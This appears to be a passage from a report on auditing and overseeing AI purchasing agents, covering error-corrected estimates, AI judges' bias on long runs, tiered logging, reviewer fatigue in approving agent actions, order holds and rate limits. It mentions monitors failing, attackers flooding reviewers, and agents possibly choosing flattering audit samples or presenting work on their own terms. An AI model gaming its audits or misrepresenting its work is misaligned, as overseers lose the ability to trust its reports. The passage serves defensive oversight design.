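Suppose a checker catches 20% of bad orders and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. It flags 60 bad and 597 good orders, or 1.095% of the total, and the formula returns the correct 0.5%. If the auditor had estimated the false-alarm rate at 0.9%, the result would be 1.0%, twice the true share. An estimate of 1.1% would give a negative number. When bad orders are this rare, a small error in the estimated false-alarm rate makes the corrected figure unreliable. If a checker flags nothing, as in the batch of 100 ordering conversations, the auditor can't estimate the true share from its count.

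AI judges' error rates can also differ between short and long runs. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which three AI judges of web agents recognised 84% to 88% of the successful runs among the shortest third, but only 18% to 48% among the longest third. Applying one average correction to all agents would therefore be unfair to those with long runs. In a simulation with four agents, such a correction was biased by up to 24.5 percentage points and never produced the correct ranking in 250 trials.

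The remedy that Ameur and colleagues recommend is to have people check a random selection of runs, with a known probability for each. The estimate is then

*θ̂* = (1/*n*) Σ [*mᵢ* + (*Rᵢ*/*φᵢ*)(*Yᵢ* − *mᵢ*)].

In an audit for bad orders, *n* is the number of orders and *mᵢ* is the predicted probability that order *i* is bad. *φᵢ* is the probability that a person reads the order, *Rᵢ* is 1 if someone does and 0 otherwise, and *Yᵢ* is the reader's verdict, with 1 for bad. The estimate weights each reader's correction by 1/*φᵢ* because it also represents similar orders that nobody read. If the random selection follows these probabilities and the readers' verdicts are right, the estimate is unbiased even when the predictions are poor. In the simulation with four agents, this method kept the bias below 0.3 points.

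With *mᵢ* set to 0, the auditor can calculate the estimate by hand. The auditor reads all 657 orders that the weak checker flagged and finds 60 bad ones, then reads a random 1% of the other 59,343 and finds two more. The estimate is 60 + 2 × 100 = 260 bad orders, not far from the true 300. The reading takes about 310 hours. Reading the same number of orders at random would estimate the total slightly more precisely, so a checker this weak doesn't help to measure the damage. But random reading would find only about six bad orders, so the checker is useful for finding those that the company can still cancel.

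An auditor who checks the results every day and stops once they seem clear will be wrong too often. In 200 simulated audits, Ameur and colleagues recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every case. The intervals all contained the true value in only 53.5% of the audits, compared with 99.5% for wider intervals designed for repeated checks. The guarantee for the wider intervals holds only while the agent stays the same, so the auditor has to start a new count after each configuration change.

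### What it costs to store everything

All these methods need records of ordinary decisions as well as suspicious ones. At 2,000 orders an hour, the agents make 17.52 million decisions a year. Compact records of 40 kB each would take up about 0.7 TB a year. Records that include the full context and raw output of every model call might reach 1 MB each, or about 17.5 TB a year.

At an assumed price of $0.02 per gigabyte a month, keeping the larger set for a year costs about $4,200, roughly the loss from one bad order. If the company keeps each year's records for ten years, the annual bill rises to about $42,000. The extra cost of backups, searches and access controls is a better reason not to keep everything than the price of storage, and so is the need to protect the additional personal data and confidential prices in full records.

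A company can instead record in tiers. The thresholds in this table are only an example:

| Decisions | What the company keeps | Share of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| All | Compact record: data read, limits checked, configuration, order and result | 100% |
| High-value orders, new suppliers, rejections, overrides, and the first orders after a change | Full trace as well | 4% |
| Random selection of the rest | Full trace as well | 1% |

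If a full trace takes 1 MB and includes the compact record, this comes to about 1.5 TB a year. However, the company has to judge the risk before it knows which orders are bad. The 300 bad orders looked routine, so about 99% of them would have only a compact record. That record must therefore contain the stock figures the agent read and the feed's position. The company could also keep every full trace for 90 days, which takes about 4.3 TB, and then delete those outside the higher tiers. In this case it noticed the problem after 30 hours, so all the full traces would still exist.

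The harness should choose the random 1%. If the agent chose it, the selection could favour orders that went smoothly.

### Whether human approval means anything at this pace

To spend 15 minutes on each of 2,000 orders an hour, the company would need 500 people reviewing at any one time. Six people could review them all if they spent 10 seconds on each, which is enough time to read the quantity and price but not to check the stock.

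The best available figures on approval under load come from programming. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's coding agent used to ask users before running most commands, and that they approved 97% of these requests. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while an automated check stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

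Anthropic was promoting the automated check, and the testers might have been more careful on their own projects. The experiment also doesn't show how often the check blocks harmless commands, because all the planted commands were dangerous. Even so, purchasing reviewers could plausibly do worse than the testers, because a dangerous command is easier to spot than a bad order for 980 units at $12, which looks like any other order.

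More approvals can therefore make a company less safe, as *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues. Suppose the rates from coding also applied to purchasing. If reviewers had to approve all 60,000 orders and stopped 5% of the bad ones, they would stop 15. If they saw only the 897 orders that a rule had flagged and stayed alert enough to stop 17% of the bad ones, they would stop 51. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has argued for sending people only the higher-impact or uncertain actions. It also warns that attackers may flood reviewers with requests to tire them.

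An auditor can't see fatigue in a log that records only "approved". *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that this kind of failure can go unnoticed long before anything visibly breaks. The log should therefore record how long the reviewer had the order open and how many others they approved that hour. The company can also plant known bad orders in the approval queue, set up so that they can't reach the supplier, and count how many its reviewers stop. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) criticises agents for presenting their work on their own terms, so the reviewer's screen for the example order should show the ERP system's figure of 800 on order beside the agent's 0.

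People may review better when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections were probably matters of taste, but they suggest that users read the plans. The equivalent in purchasing is to approve an agent's configuration before it goes live. If the agent will place 60,000 orders in 30 hours, it is worth spending a full day on that approval.

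### Delays, cancellations and rate limits

Approval matters less when the company can undo an order. In interviews and a survey of software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that people gave up reviewing details under time pressure. It suggests considering reversibility when deciding whether to grant permission.

One way to do this is to delay each order after the agent decides to place it. The harness holds the order for 15 minutes and reads the stock again before sending it. The wait hardly matters when deliveries take 5 or 21 days, but this won't work for a freight quote that expires within 15 minutes.

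In the example, a simple hold would have failed. The harness would have held the 02:08 order until 02:23, and with the feed's 12-minute delay, it would not have appeared in the feed until 02:35. The second check of the 02:14 order, at 02:29, would still have shown nothing on order. The hold works only if the ERP system lists a held order as pending as soon as the agent decides to place it. The 800 units would then have appeared in the feed at 02:20, in time for the check. With a longer hold, each agent could see the other's pending order and both could withdraw, so the harness should count only orders decided before the one it is checking.

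A cancellation window gives the company time to check every order against its rules after the agents have sent it. If suppliers accept free cancellations for 24 hours, a company that discovers the problem after 30 hours can still cancel 240 of the 300 bad orders and avoid $960,000 of the loss. If it runs the checks every hour and cancels promptly, about 10 bad orders build up between checks. Suppliers may charge for the right to cancel, and some ship orders within hours.

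A rate limit restricts how much agents can do before someone looks. A cap on total orders would have helped little here, because the 10 bad orders an hour were hidden among 2,000 normal ones. A limit of one order per item every 30 minutes would have stopped the 02:14 order, provided it counted orders at the gateway and not from the late feed. It would also hold up some orders the company needs, such as a second purchase after a sudden large sale, but these are few enough for a person to read.
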